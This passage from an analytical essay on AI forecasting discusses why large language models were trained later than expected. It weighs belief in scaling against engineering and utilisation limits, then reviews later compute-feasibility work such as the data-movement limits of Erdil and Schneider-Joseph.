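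The record since 2020 supports this. According to the same review, Cotra came close on spending and price without modelling any engineering. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year but which turned out to be about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image networks, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. With updated figures, a later version of the model by the forecaster Tom Davidson gives 2030 instead of 2043 as the date for human-level AI.

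The defence is weaker in two situations. The first is a short-term forecast, like Jones's, which a delay of a year or two could make wrong. The second is a continuing fall in utilisation. A single loss of utilisation shifts the date once, but if each larger run were less efficient than the last, computation would grow more slowly every year. Continuous effort kept utilisation steady at one-third, and that effort may not always succeed.

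### Belief in scaling

Gwern offered a different reason for the lack of GPT-3-sized models. He thought Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, budgets and people, but did not believe that simply making networks larger would lead to general intelligence. In his account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea, and built sparse models like GShard's because it could use them in Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reproduce the brain module by module, and would scale up a method only after finding the right one for each module.

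OpenAI had less money and fewer people than its rivals, so it made a start-up's bet on an idea they rejected. Gwern argued that rivals could copy the result fairly easily and that the computing was trivial by the standards of big science, but that these competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions". He quoted Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, as saying that the ideas already existed and that data, computing and conviction were missing.

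Other evidence from the period fits this. Google had tested the memory use of an 84-billion-parameter transformer in 2018, and by May 2020 Microsoft's engineers had run a 170-billion-parameter model in a speed test. Neither company then trained such a model. Gwern acknowledged the role of engineering in a parenthesis, "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes", but did not think it decisive. When a reader of Jones's post asked whether technical problems might prevent large jumps in size, Gwern again answered that Google and DeepMind did not believe in scaling.

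Gwern had thin evidence about the companies' private views, since he relied largely on their published work and on the disdain for scaling that he saw on Twitter. He also noted that nobody had published a dense model larger than Turing-NLG in the five months between the GPT-3 paper and 26 October 2020, but one would expect the same if such a model took a year to engineer. DeepMind had trained the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by the end of 2020. This suggests that Gwern was right about DeepMind's ability, but that its doubts about scaling were weaker than he thought or soon passed.

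### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be internal company records of when engineers first proposed a large model, when managers approved it, when the first attempt began and when an attempt succeeded. A long wait for approval would suggest a lack of money or of belief in the project, while a long wait between approval and success would suggest engineering difficulties. Public records mostly give only the publication date, which reflects both delays.

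Records of failed runs would also help test Gwern's argument. If believing in scale was the hard part, organisations that tried should usually have succeeded quickly. BigScience believed in scale and had access to chips, but spent months on a 104-billion-parameter model that never worked. One case shows little about how common such failures were, because companies rarely publish them. A few more from Google or Microsoft would weaken the argument considerably.

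Comparing teams before and after good software became public could show how much engineering had held them back, but NVIDIA's code, the A100 and wider acceptance of scaling all arrived within about a year of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. Groups that had the new chips but did not use the shared code would be the most informative. The clearest example is DeepMind, which trained Gopher before NVIDIA released its combined method. DeepMind's speed suggests that a laboratory with strong engineers did not need to wait for the public tools, but it is much weaker evidence about groups without such engineers.

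### Forecasts since 2023

Forecasters have since begun to model some of what the 2018 and 2020 forecasts left out. The most direct attempt is *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). Its simulator tries different ways of splitting a model and calculates how long the chips spend moving data within and between GPUs. This lets it calculate utilisation instead of assuming it.

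They found that, for a three-month run with 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall at about 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest run at the time. The best available links between servers would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰. Beyond about 10³¹, a run cannot finish in three months even at low utilisation.

The final limit is that some work has to happen in order. Each training step needs the weights from the step before, and each layer needs the output of the layer below. More chips make the arithmetic faster, but they don't remove the fixed delay in each message. For GPT-3, these delays add up to only 12 minutes, assuming 94,000 updates, 384 all-reduces per update and 20 microseconds per all-reduce. In a run tens of millions of times larger, they could take up the whole three months. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers, would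 raise the limit if researchers can make them learn well.

Their limit of 10³¹ FLOP is also the lowest of Cotra's medians, so most of the runs she expected companies to pay for could not have been finished in three months on 2024 technology. The conflict is reduced because she expected better algorithms to cut the requirement by a factor of between 10 and 100,000, and chips and links will improve as well. Forecasters can now ask whether a run is feasible as well as whether anyone can afford it.

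Erdil and Schneider-Joseph still leave out labour. Their simulator finds the best way to split the work, and they expect real runs to do worse. Estimates of what a model costs now often include salaries. Leaked figures show that OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022 and $89 million on staff, or 18% of the total. Staff's share of the budget does not measure how long it takes to get a new method working, or how few people can build it.

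Other forecasters expect AI to do more and more of the engineering. In 2023 Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date in Cotra's framework from 2053 to 2043. Many forecasts now also track how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would seriously accelerate its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Such forecasts should be more reliable for small experiments, which agents can repeat thousands of times, than for faults that appear only when a full cluster runs and are expensive to reproduce.

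When a developer does not publish how much computation it used to train a model, as OpenAI did not for GPT-4, forecasters still have to rely on outside estimates. If those estimates are too high, forecasters will credit too much of the progress to computation and too little to better methods.

Checking an old forecast also depends on such estimates. Cotra's model allowed for a billion-dollar run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which is 20 times the outside estimate for GPT-4. Forecast dates are less sensitive to errors in compute estimates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 4.2-fold annual growth, at which training runs would reach their first limit in about 2027. If their starting figure was double the true value, that date would be only about six months later.
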